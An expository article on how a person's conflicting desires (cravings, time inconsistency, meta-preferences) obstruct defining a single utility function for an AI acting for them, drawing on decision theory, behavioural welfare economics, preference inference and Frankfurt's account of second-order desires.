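# Conflicting Desires Within One Person and the Definition of a Utility Function

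## What a utility function is, and how conflicting desires stand in its way

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes that a person or machine prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe what people want, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to specify what a machine should aim for. The machine estimates how likely each outcome is under each available action, then takes the action with the highest utility on average. But people often want things that cannot all happen. Someone can want a cigarette, want to be healthy and want not to want the cigarette, all at the same time. A machine acting for that person needs a single utility function, so somebody has to decide which of these desires to include and how much each one counts.

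A desire, in the broad sense used here, is any mental state that inclines a person towards an outcome, whether or not the person acts on it or approves of it. A preference ranks one option above another, either for the whole person or for one desire alone. A maximiser is a system that picks the available action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action with an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 5, so a maximiser would instead choose an action certain to lead to an outcome worth 6.

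The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* follow modern usage in defining the utility of an outcome as the extent to which the agent wants it to come about, for whatever reason. Until the early twentieth century, most writers took utility to be something a person feels, often pleasure minus pain. A soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades can be maximising utility in the modern sense, though hardly pleasure. Assigning an outcome a high utility also does not imply approving of it. The notes describe a person in an abusive relationship whose strong desire to please her partner leads her to do things that degrade her. She may be acting exactly as her utilities require, and the fault, if there is one, lies in her desires. A machine built to maximise her utility function would therefore not necessarily do her any good.

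### The axioms and the theorem

The standard account of when a person has a utility function comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It sets conditions on the person's preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Later textbooks usually list four conditions.

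Completeness means that for any two options the person prefers one, prefers the other, or finds them equally good, so "I can't compare them" is not an allowed answer. The political scientist Nurmi notes in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had some doubts about completeness. Transitivity means that someone who prefers tea to water, and water to vinegar, also prefers tea to vinegar. Continuity means that some gamble between tea and vinegar is exactly as good, to this person, as water for certain. It rules out an outcome so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it is not worth taking. Independence means that someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss that gives tea on heads and water on tails to one that gives coffee on heads and water on tails. Both gambles give water on tails, so that shared outcome should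 make no difference.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions has a utility function such that they always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. To construct it, we assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its matching gamble, so every lottery reduces to an overall chance of the best outcome against the worst, and the person prefers the larger chance. The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention, and any other two numbers would do if the best outcome gets the larger one.

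Weaker conditions are enough when the outcome of each choice is certain. Nurmi cites the standard result that, in such cases, anyone who acts on complete, transitive and continuous preferences counts as maximising a utility function.

Under the theorem, if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, a utility function can summarise them numerically. Whether actual people meet those conditions is a matter for experiment. The theorem also does not determine which desires ought to count. An addict who would consistently trade anything for more of the drug has a utility function on the same terms as a monk. The theorem applies only to people whose preferences are already consistent, and someone with conflicting desires may not have consistent preferences.

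Whether a person's desires are consistent can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Emily hesitates between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red more or less arbitrarily, and then refuses an offer of a pound to swap it for the blue. Her choices are inconsistent if the outcomes are simply "has the red mug" and "has the blue mug", but not if giving up something one owns is a different outcome from never having had it. The finer description seems right for Emily, but redescribing outcomes needs some restraint, because an analyst free to add a new feature after every odd choice could make almost any behaviour look consistent.

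Having many motives does not by itself prevent a person from having a utility function, since a utility function can have any number of terms, as Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *Fake Utility Functions*, a blog post on why no simple formula will capture human values. On his account, humans have a great many desires that do not derive from one another, and a powerful AI that served all but one of them could still produce something horrible. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a reason to think that a person's motives must be weighed somehow into a single ranking. A person facing a decision cannot take one action on moral grounds and a different one on emotional grounds. That argument seems sound, but it does not establish that the weighing would come out the same way tomorrow, or that a helper should serve the desire that happened to carry the most weight.

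### Four kinds of inner conflict

A person can have two conflicting desires at the same time. For example, a woman offered a job abroad may want both to take it and to live near her ailing father. This kind of conflict poses the least difficulty for the theory. If she has a steady sense of how much of one she would give up for the other, she has a utility function, even if the choice is painful.

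A desire now can also clash with a desire later. Many people would take 500 dollars today over 505 tomorrow, yet would take 505 dollars in 366 days over 500 in 365. After a year, the second choice has become the first, so a person who planned to wait for the 505 dollars will want to take the 500 instead. Their ranking at each moment may be orderly, but the two rankings conflict, so a machine acting for them over the whole year needs a way to determine which one to follow.

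In other cases a desire conflicts with a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or how much they should count. For example, a man may feel slightly pleased whenever his brother fails at something, and wish he did not. His envy is a preference about events in his brother's life, but his wish is a preference about his own state of mind, so a utility function whose outcomes cover only what happens to the brother cannot represent it.

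Finally, a person can want something without enjoying it. Someone scrolling through a feed at two in the morning wants to see the next item but gets nothing from it. This doesn't require a second, conflicting desire. Another ten minutes of scrolling may rank high on the modern definition of utility as a measure of wanting, but it would rank near the bottom on the old definition of utility as a measure of pleasure.

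### How a conflict becomes a cycle

Conflicting desires most clearly stand in the way of a utility function when they make a person's preferences intransitive. For example, a person might be choosing between a burger (A), grilled fish (B) and beans on toast (C), and care equally about taste, health and price.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | A | B | C |
| Health | B | C | A |
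| Price | C | A | B |

Suppose the person prefers whichever of two meals is better on most of three criteria: taste, health and price. The burger beats the fish on taste and price, the fish beats the beans on taste and health, and the beans beat the burger on health and price. So the person prefers the burger to the fish, the fish to the beans, and the beans to the burger. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(burger) > u(fish) > u(beans) > u(burger), which would make u(burger) greater than itself.

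Each criterion gives a consistent ranking on its own, but the rule for combining them produces a circle. A machine that compares two meals and then compares the winner with the third will always serve the meal left out of the first comparison. The person gets beans if the machine starts with burger and fish, but a burger if it starts with fish and beans. Someone willing to pay a few pence for each improvement could pay for a series of swaps and end up with the meal they started with.

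The mathematician Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that real people behave like this. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes May's experiment, in which 62 college students chose between three imaginary marriage partners, x, y and z. From best to worst, the partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in beauty; and z, x, y in wealth. The students compared them two at a time, on separate occasions, and had to pick one from each pair, without ties. Seventeen of the 62, about 27 per cent, chose in a circle, picking x over y, y over z, and z over x. May explained these circular choices as the result of picking the partner who was better on two of the three criteria.

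The figure of 27 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems. Three choices between pairs can come out in eight ways, two of which are circles, so students who tossed a coin each time would produce a circle about a quarter of the time. The direction of the circles is harder to explain by chance. Random circles would run each way about equally often, but all seventeen ran the way the majority of criteria pointed. The odds against that happening by luck are about 130,000 to one.

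This bears on the most common objection, that the students couldn't declare a tie, so those who were indifferent had to pick somebody. Moscati reports that several later economists explained the circles this way. But picks made out of indifference should scatter, and these did not. The sociologist Arnold Rose made a similar argument in 1957. He asked 74 students which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, and only three students avoided circles. When he repeated the exercise two months later, more than 90 per cent of the original circles had gone and new ones had taken their place, which looks like carelessness. The circles that recurred involved crimes the students had first rated nearly equal. Rose concluded that true intransitivity is very rare, if it exists at all. His evidence is good for judgements of seriousness, which is roughly a single scale, but May designed his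 options so that three scales would conflict.

The economist Andreas Papandreou presented a similar study at the same 1952 meeting where May first reported his results. He asked 18 students to choose repeatedly between bundles of tickets, such as three basketball games and one concert or two of each. He tested a looser condition, on how often a person chooses one bundle over another, and found at least 704 of 810 cases compatible with it. As Moscati notes, the two sets of results don't contradict each other, because they test different axioms. Papandreou's bundles also lay along a line from mostly basketball to mostly music, which made the three-way split that May had arranged unlikely.

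Later evidence is mixed. *Transitive Mate Preferences* returned to romantic partners and had people choose repeatedly between the same kinds of pairs, which helps to separate a stable circle from a mistake. It compared four models that assume transitivity with four that allow it to fail, and all the transitive models fitted the choices better overall. This test was more careful than the one from 1954, and it suggests that most people's preferences for partners are transitive. However, Butler (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found that circles can be the most common pattern when people choose between lotteries designed like the following three. Each lottery pays one of three amounts with equal chances. The first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second pays 1, 6 or 8, and the third pays 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second five times in nine, and the second beats the third, and the third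 the first, equally often. A person who favours the likelier winner in each pair will therefore choose in a circle.

Two criteria, such as prize size and the chance of winning, can also produce cyclic preferences without majority voting. Nurmi describes a series of lotteries, each with a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance of winning than the one before. It is natural to prefer each lottery to the next because the larger prize stands out, but to prefer the last to the first because the difference in odds is too big to ignore. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that people do choose this way, though researchers still dispute how much of his data reflects settled preference and how much reflects noise.

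May thought such findings showed that utility theory could not capture people's preferences, even approximately, in many economic situations. That is too strong, since 45 of the 62 students in the experiment gave an order that a utility function could represent. A safer reading is that circular preferences appear when options are finely balanced across several criteria and the chooser looks only at which option is better on each. Nurmi denies that such preferences are irrational, since a person may have one good reason for preferring A to B and another for preferring C to A. That may be right, and a person can live with circular preferences, but a maximiser needs a number for each option, and no set of numbers can represent a circle.

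Circular preferences can be avoided by using the strength of each preference as well as the ranking. If each criterion gives every option a score and the machine adds up the scores, the preferences can't be circular, because the totals can always be put in order. But someone has to decide how much a point on one criterion is worth in points on another, and when the criteria are one person's conflicting desires, it is not obvious who that would be.

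### The smoker and the household AI

Suppose a household AI shops for a smoker who wants to quit. The AI can keep cigarettes in stock, lock them in a box that opens after an hour, or remove them from the house. The smoker would rank these three actions in one order based on craving and in the opposite order based on the wish for health.

| Action | Craving | Wish for health |
|---|---|---|
| Stock cigarettes | 1 | 0 |
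| Lock them in the box | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Remove them | 0 | 1 |

The scores have the same meaning as in the theorem. Judged by the craving alone, the box is as good as a 40 per cent chance of finding cigarettes in the cupboard and a 60 per cent chance of finding none. Judged by health alone, it is as good as a 70 per cent chance that the cigarettes are gone and a 30 per cent chance that they are freely available. Each column's scale runs from its own worst outcome to its own best, so the table does not show how a full point of craving compares with a full point of health.

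The smoker also wishes not to have the craving. That wish has no column of scores because it is about the craving itself, not the contents of the cupboard. One person might take it as a reason to shrink the craving's scores, another as a reason to remove them, and a third as a reason to help the craving fade.

No action is better than another on both columns, so the AI cannot simply do whatever all the smoker's desires favour. A majority vote between two desires ends in a tie. The AI cannot avoid the choice by doing nothing, because that also leaves the cupboard in one of the three states. Asking the smoker doesn't settle it either, because the smoker may say "remove them" after breakfast and "where are they?" at ten at night, and the AI then needs a rule about which answer to act on. If the designers never write a rule down, the system will still follow one that it picked up from its training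 data and that nobody has thought about.

Five answers have serious defenders. The AI could base the function on the smoker's choices, which would include the craving if the smoker keeps lighting up. It could count only the desires that the smoker endorses on reflection. It could treat one valuation system in the smoker's brain as the source of what the smoker really values, and the influence of any rival system as error. It could put the strengths of all the desires on a common scale and weigh them, including both the craving and the wish not to crave. Or it could leave the conflicting desires unranked, which means giving up on a single function and accepting that, for this smoker, some of the three actions are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good.

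## The view that a person's choices settle which desires count

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. If someone takes tea when coffee is also available, an economist infers a preference for tea over coffee, called a revealed preference. A household AI could treat the smoker in the same way. It would give the craving a large weight in the utility function if the smoker lights up every evening, and give the wish for health more weight than the craving if they rarely smoke.

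This approach has several advantages. It relies on choices, which people can observe, unlike desires. A smoker gives up nothing by saying that health matters most, but gives up a cigarette by leaving it in the packet, so their behaviour is better evidence than their words of how they trade smoking against health. The observer also does not have to decide which desires are good. A designer who leaves out the craving because smoking is bad for people replaces the smoker's judgement with their own, and could do the same with a taste for motorcycling. The philosopher Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, mentions further advantages for AI. A system can obtain data on behaviour and react to it in real time without waiting for instructions, and welfare economists have already studied the method closely.

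In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) distinguish two reasons for going by choices. The first is that choices are evidence of a person's true objectives, and the second is that choices have authority whatever lies behind them. Bernheim and Rangel accept the second, writing that "choices provide appropriate guidance because they are choices". In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends this position by arguing that it needs no assumptions about hidden objectives that may be impossible to check. Several of the results below greatly weaken the first reason but barely affect the second.

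### How choices can show a temptation

A smoker who resists a craving makes the same final choice as someone who has no craving, so that choice alone does not reveal the inner conflict. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, infer the conflict from an earlier choice. In their example, a woman chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. Suppose she prefers a vegetarian restaurant to one that serves the same vegetarian dish and also a hamburger. In standard theory, an extra option cannot make anyone worse off, because they can ignore it. But if she avoids the hamburger in advance, having it on the menu must make her worse off.

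In their model, a set of options A has the value

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over the options in A. The function u ranks options as the person would if they could commit to one in advance, and v measures how tempting each option is. When the moment comes, the person takes the option with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between the two rankings. The value of the set is then u(x) for the option taken, minus the difference in v between the most tempting option and that one. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret this difference as the cost of self-control.

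Suppose the smoker's numbers are as follows.

| Option | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Abstain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a home without cigarettes, the smoker can only abstain, and the home is worth (1 + 0) − 0 = 1. In a home with cigarettes, the smoker still abstains, because 1 is more than 0.6, but the most tempting option now has a v of 0.6, so the home is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The smoker therefore prefers the first home, despite abstaining in both. If the craving were stronger, with a v of 1.5, the smoker would give in, and the home with cigarettes would be worth 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. A home where smoking is the only option would also be worth 0, because being able to abstain doesn't help a smoker who won't do it.

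The model also puts the craving and the wish for health on one scale, using only the smoker's choices. A value of 0.4 means that the smoker is indifferent between a home with cigarettes and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of a home without them and a 60 per cent chance of a home where smoking is unavoidable. An observer who found that point of indifference could infer that the cost of self-control is 0.6.

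Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a person's preferences over sets of options fit the formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Three are versions of familiar axioms (completeness with transitivity, continuity, and independence). Under the fourth, which they call Set Betweenness, someone who likes set A at least as much as set B must like the combined set no more than A and no less than B. A person without temptations would like the combined set exactly as much as A, because they would pick the best option in it. Set Betweenness allows the extra options to make a set worse, but only through the most tempting one.

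That last restriction is questionable. A smoker might cope with having either cigarettes or whisky in the kitchen, but find having both worse than having either one alone. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation could accumulate in this way, or could be random, and they exclude such cases to stay close to the standard theory. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that the excluded cases are plausible and may matter in applications, and proposes two weaker axioms. The dispute is about the form of the model. It does not undermine the point that a person's choice between menus can reveal a conflict that is not visible when they choose from a menu.

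A bigger limitation for a household AI is that the model needs data on what the smoker does before the evening. Someone watching only the evenings would see a person who abstains, and could not tell a v of 0.6 from a v of 0. To distinguish them, the observer would need to see whether the smoker clears out the cupboard beforehand. Experiments on commitment devices provide similar evidence by letting people restrict or penalise their own later choices.

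The model also gives priority to the person's morning preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that removing a temptation makes the person unambiguously better off. An older approach, which began with the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s, treats the person in the morning and at lunchtime as two selves with different preferences, so removing the hamburger helps one and harms the other. For someone who always gives in, the two approaches predict the same behaviour. They differ on whether the person gains, and no observation of the person's behaviour could settle that.

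### Keeping only the rankings that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel replace revealed preference with a stricter relation, in which x is better than y for a given person only if that person never chooses y when x is available. This must hold for every set of options that contains both, and regardless of circumstances such as the time of day, the order in which a shop displays the goods, or which option is the default. If the person's ranking of x and y reverses in some circumstance, the relation ranks neither above the other, and Bernheim and Rangel do not try to say which self is right.

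This removes the circles that May's experiment found. Suppose the diner with circular preferences over burger, fish and beans sees all three on one menu and takes the burger. The diner has chosen the burger with beans available, so the ranking of beans over burger does not hold in every situation and is dropped. The rankings of burger over fish and fish over beans remain.

The same reasoning works for any circle. If each option were unambiguously better than the next, a person offered all of them at once could not choose any, because a better one would always be available. But people do choose something, so Bernheim and Rangel's relation never forms a circle, however erratic the choices. It need not be transitive, though, and here it does not rank the burger above the beans. They also prove that the relation never overrules a choice, and that any rule that ranked more pairs would sometimes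 rank an option the person picked below another that was available.

For the smoker, however, the rule gives no ranking. At breakfast they choose not to have a cigarette that evening, but at ten that night they choose to have one. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a choice of this form. Some people would say the earlier choice is the better guide, because the person makes it away from whatever causes lapses of self-control. Others would say the later choice is better, because people properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone cannot settle the matter.

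Describing the options more finely, as one could with Emily's mug, makes the smoker consistent but leaves the AI with no guidance. An observer could remove the inconsistency by treating "a cigarette chosen by the smoker at breakfast" and "a cigarette chosen by the smoker at ten" as different options. But once the AI does the shopping, the option becomes "a cigarette chosen by the AI", and the smoker has never made a choice about that.

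Even a mild bias toward the present can leave Bernheim and Rangel's rule unable to rank options that are very different in value. Suppose a person values anything in the future at 95 per cent of what it would be worth today, with no further discount for distance. For a benefit a year away to be unambiguously better than a cigarette now, their formula requires it to be about 135 million times as large. This is because some series of daily offers could lead the person from the distant benefit to the cigarette, with a loss of 5 per cent at each step, and the rule discards any ranking that some series of offers can reverse. Bernheim and Rangel note that when periods are short, the rule may be useful only for short-term problems such as procrastination.

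Their remedy is to let an analyst exclude some choices as poor guides, such as those made when the presentation confused or manipulated the person. They ask the analyst to justify each exclusion explicitly, using objective criteria where possible. This is sensible, but in the smoker's case the analyst must still decide which desire counts, because excluding the choice at ten favors the wish for health, while excluding the choice at breakfast favors the craving.

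### How many desires lie behind a set of choices

Perhaps an observer could do better by inferring the several desires behind inconsistent choices. A single ranking cannot explain the diner's choices, but two or three rankings might. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, studied how many rankings are needed. They considered a person who picks one option from every possible set of options. They counted a collection of rankings as explaining these picks if each pick is the best option in its set according to at least one of the rankings.

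Their first result is that N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain a person's choices among N options. To prove this, let b be an option that the person does not choose from the full set. For each of the other N − 1 options, take a ranking that puts that option first and b second. If the person chooses an option other than b, the ranking with that option on top explains the choice. If the person chooses b from some set, that set is missing at least one option, and the ranking with the missing option on top explains the choice, because b comes next.

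Two rankings are enough to account for all the diner's choices among the three meals, including the burger from the full menu. With the fish as b, one ranks the burger first, the fish second and the beans third, and the other reverses that order. The first happens to match the diner's ranking by taste. The second matches none of the three criteria the diner used, so the shortest explanation of the behaviour includes a motive that the diner does not have.

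Kalai and colleagues consider an explanation more meaningful when it uses fewer rankings, and they treat choices explained by a single ranking as ordinary rationality. But they also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that can be explained with fewer than the maximum of N − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero. This matters less in practice than it might seem, because real people do not choose in arbitrary patterns. However, counting rankings can mislead even when the behaviour is simple. Kalai and colleagues describe a guest at a college tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. By their formula, the smallest explanation uses three rankings with eight slices and six with 64. Someone who knew that the guest likes cake but doesn't want to look greedy could explain the choices without these rankings, but that knowledge comes from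 the context and not from the choices themselves.

One might object that this method lets a single desire determine each decision, whereas in real conflicts a person balances several desires at once. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, studied models in which some procedure combines the utility functions of several selves into a choice. They found that even if a researcher knows exactly how the selves combine, such a model typically makes no testable predictions unless the number of selves is limited, because with enough selves it can fit nearly any choices. An earlier version, Ambrus and Rozen (2012), *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, found that if the combining procedure does not depend on the scale of the utilities, the model usually needs at most five selves for each inconsistency in the choices.

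Someone who describes a smoker as having a craving and a wish for health is assuming that the smoker has two desires. The assumption is reasonable because the smoker reports both, but an AI that treated choices as its only evidence could not confirm it.

### Why any goal fits any behaviour

The results so far assume that a person's actions satisfy whichever desire is in charge. But people also forget things, misjudge odds and give in to habits, so an observer who wants to know their goals must decide which of their actions were errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed how much the inferred goals depend on that decision.

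They describe a person as having two components, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, which serves as the utility function here, assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner, which includes all the person's biases, turns the reward function into a policy, a complete list of what the person does in every situation. The observer sees the policy and tries to infer the reward function from it.

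Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. As they note, the proof is trivial. A planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed behaviour will fit that behaviour whatever reward it is given. The smoker's behaviour in the evenings is therefore compatible with a love of smoking, a hatred of it, or a passion for something unrelated.

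Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that an observer cannot rule out the silly explanations by applying Occam's razor and taking the simplest. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Running a planner on its reward yields the policy, so no planner-reward pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because a few extra lines of code will build each of them from the policy.

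| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour | Zero for everything | Has no goals at all |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what they do and never errs |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to avoid everything they do and always errs |

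A sensible account of the smoker might be that they value their health but smoke anyway because of a bias towards the present. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any such account is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, it would have to explain why thinking of an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person from one conversation to the next. They present this claim as a conjecture, not a theorem. Little depends on it, because Occam's razor would give no reason to prefer the sensible account even if it were as simple as the absurd ones.

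Their result about reversed goals does not depend on any conjecture about what is sensible. On one account, the smoker values health. If we flip the sign of every reward, the smoker values illness instead. If we also alter the planner so that it first flips the sign back, the two changes cancel and the behaviour is exactly the same. The reversed account is longer only by the instructions for two sign changes. An AI guided by simplicity would have almost no reason to favour one account over the other, and if it picked wrongly it would work to make the smoker ill.

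The results assume a programming language that can express basic operations, such as changing a sign, in a short program. This assumption is needed because a program's length depends on the language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account takes one symbol and every other account takes pages. The restriction seems fair, because designing such a language requires already knowing which account is sensible.

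More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation. The competing accounts all predict the same behaviour, so no experiment could distinguish them. This is worse than the usual ambiguity in inferring goals from behaviour, which an observer can reduce by watching a rational agent in a wider range of environments. Asking the smoker does not help either, because the answer is also behaviour, and a planner can produce sincere or mistaken statements.

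An observer can solve this problem only by adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. This is a claim, not derived from the observations, about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. An example would be that people are more likely to be in error when they act against a plan they made calmly. Such an assumption rules out some pairs of planner and reward, and the data can then help to choose among the rest. Armstrong has since proposed one that starts from the comparisons people make in their own mental models.

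### Learning goals with a model of the mistakes

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, so a theorem that implied this was impossible would be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann instead conclude that people who agree about a friend's motives must share assumptions that none of them learned from watching the friend, since the mathematics applies to human observers too. A programmer could try to give a machine the same assumptions.

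The most common method in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, assumes that people are rational apart from random noise, so that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. If a person smokes on nine evenings out of ten, the standard formula implies that they value smoking more than abstaining by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2 units. The method therefore treats the one evening without smoking as the mistake, and cannot represent smoking as an error that the person makes almost every night.

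Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman addressed this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* and a companion paper, both from 2015. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the work uses Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, impatience that makes people reverse their plans as a reward gets close.

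An invented example shows why this can succeed when the list of possible biases is fixed. Suppose the smoker throws away their cigarettes in the morning and buys more at night. If they value health but are biased towards the present, they might have an 80 per cent chance of throwing the packet away on a given morning. If they simply love smoking and their choices include some random noise, the chance might be 5 per cent. Each morning they throw the packet away multiplies the odds in favour of the first account by 16, so three such mornings multiply them by 4,096.

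On a third possible account, the smoker loves smoking, and the bias operates in the morning, when the memory of a doctor's lecture makes them act against what they really want. If this account also gives an 80 per cent chance that they throw the packet away, and predicts the same purchases at night, then no number of recorded mornings will change the odds between it and the account on which they value health. Unlike a person who always does the reverse of what they want, this smoker is plausible, and some smokers probably are like that. If a model infers from this data that the smoker values health, that is because its designers included present bias in the list of possible accounts and left out morning guilt.

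Explicit models of bias are still useful. They let people inspect the assumption and argue about it, which is an improvement on treating every habit as a preference. But a machine with a wrong model of the person can become very confident in a wrong answer. One later approach that Armstrong and Mindermann find promising starts from a nearly rational planner and lets it adapt to a person's systematic errors, so designers need not name every bias in advance. This approach still assumes that the person is nearly rational, though that is a weaker assumption.

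Another possibility is to examine the person's internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think Bob probably has worse cards. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confident manner as a sign that he will win. Her action is the same in both cases, even though the goals are opposite. If an observer could see that her reasoning relied on the cards and not on Bob's face, the first explanation would seem much better. But the observer would have to know which of her brain processes represent the cards and which represent Bob, and those processes aren't labeled.

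Bernheim and Rangel can avoid this problem because their rule makes no claim about goals or mistakes. It therefore needs no planner, and a theorem that goals and mistakes cannot be separated does not apply to it. But they can never say that a person chose wrongly in the situations the analyst has kept. If a smoker's choices conflict, an AI using the rule has nothing to maximise until someone decides which choices to exclude.

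### Whether choices deserve this authority

Gabriel accepts that inferring goals from behaviour is difficult, but thinks there is a more serious problem. Even if an AI could infer a person's revealed preferences perfectly, it is not clear why those preferences should decide what it does. Satisfying them may be a weak proxy for happiness or autonomy, but people make bad choices for many reasons, and what is good for them can differ systematically from what they choose. His examples of choices that harm the chooser include addiction and severe hyperbolic discounting, which match the smoker's case almost exactly.

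Defenders of choice can fairly reply that setting a person's choices aside requires either a paternalistic judgement or a separate measure of how well the person's life is going, and Bernheim and Rangel doubt that anyone can measure this reliably. This is a good reason to leave people alone when their choices agree, but it is less persuasive when they conflict, because respecting one choice then means overruling another. If a smoker wants the cigarettes locked away at breakfast but wants to smoke them at ten, either locking them away or leaving them out overrules one of those choices.

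Gabriel has other objections that do not depend on conflict. Choices give information only about situations people have faced, so an AI that has watched someone shop for ten years may know little about what they would want in a medical emergency. Some preferences concern other people's lives, such as whom those people sleep with, and some are malicious. The man who enjoys his brother's failures, for example, might well reveal that enjoyment in what he does. An AI that automatically counted either kind of preference could restrict or hurt others.

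The most awkward objection concerns people who have adapted to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had a life of misfortune and little hope may be more easily reconciled to going without. Their choices may be consistent, and an AI that served those choices would help keep their circumstances the same. Something similar can happen to a smoker who, after enough failed attempts to quit, may stop clearing out the cupboard. Their choices at breakfast and at ten now agree, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule unambiguously ranks smoking above abstaining. They may still wish they did not want the cigarette. Buying a pill that removed the craving would reveal that wish, but without such a pill, or some other option that would change what they want, none of their choices can reveal it.

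## The view that only the desires a person endorses count

A smoker who never acts on the wish to be free of the craving can still tell someone about it. Many philosophers think wishes like this should decide which of a person's desires count. On their view, a desire counts if the person endorses it, which means approving, on reflection, of having it or of being moved by it. A household AI should therefore leave the craving out of the utility function if the smoker disowns it, and include the wish for health if the smoker endorses it. Because the smoker makes this choice instead of the designer, a smoker who was content to crave cigarettes would keep the craving in. This partly answers the charge of paternalism, but it relies heavily on the person's approval, which may be just one more desire.

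### Frankfurt's three addicts

The best-known account comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as to smoke, a first-order desire. A second-order desire, which is one kind of meta-preference, is a desire to have or to act on a first-order desire.

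A person can want to have a desire without wanting to satisfy it, so a helper cannot always infer what to do from a second-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor wants to desire the drug but does not want to take it, and might even arrange beforehand to be unable to take it. An AI that fetched the drug would have misunderstood. Frankfurt therefore gives the central role to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. For example, a man has a second-order volition if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work, rather than his other desires, to determine what he does.

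Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. He always loses the struggle, and he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but doesn't care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to strengthen the craving if it began to fade. Smokers of these three types would need different things from a household AI.

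| Smoker | Second-order volition | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | That the wish for health should win | Removes the cigarettes |
| Willing | That the craving should win | Stocks cigarettes |
| Wanton | None | The account gives no answer |

The last column applies Frankfurt's theory of free will and responsibility to a different question, how to help someone. It works badly for wantons. Frankfurt counts all animals and very young children as wantons and says that wantons are not persons. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare object that an adult without second-order volitions would surely still be a person. Either way, a parent shopping for a toddler has to count desires that the toddler has never endorsed. So a sensible rule for an AI would exclude only the desires a person disowns, not every desire the person hasn't endorsed.

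The willing addict raises a practical difficulty, because his approval of his desire for the drug makes no difference to what he does. As the philosopher Scanlon notes, it is only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on. An AI that watched him and the unwilling addict take the drug would see the same final act, and would have to learn in some other way whether each man approved of his desire.

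Second-order desires can also conflict. A smoker may want to be rid of the craving but also like being the sort of person who smokes. Frankfurt accepts that someone with an unresolved conflict like this may have no second-order volition at all. In that case, the AI has nothing to follow. He also doesn't require people to form their volitions carefully or on moral grounds, and allows that a person can be "capricious and irresponsible" about it. This does little harm to a theory of free will, but it is a reason for concern about a utility function built on those volitions.

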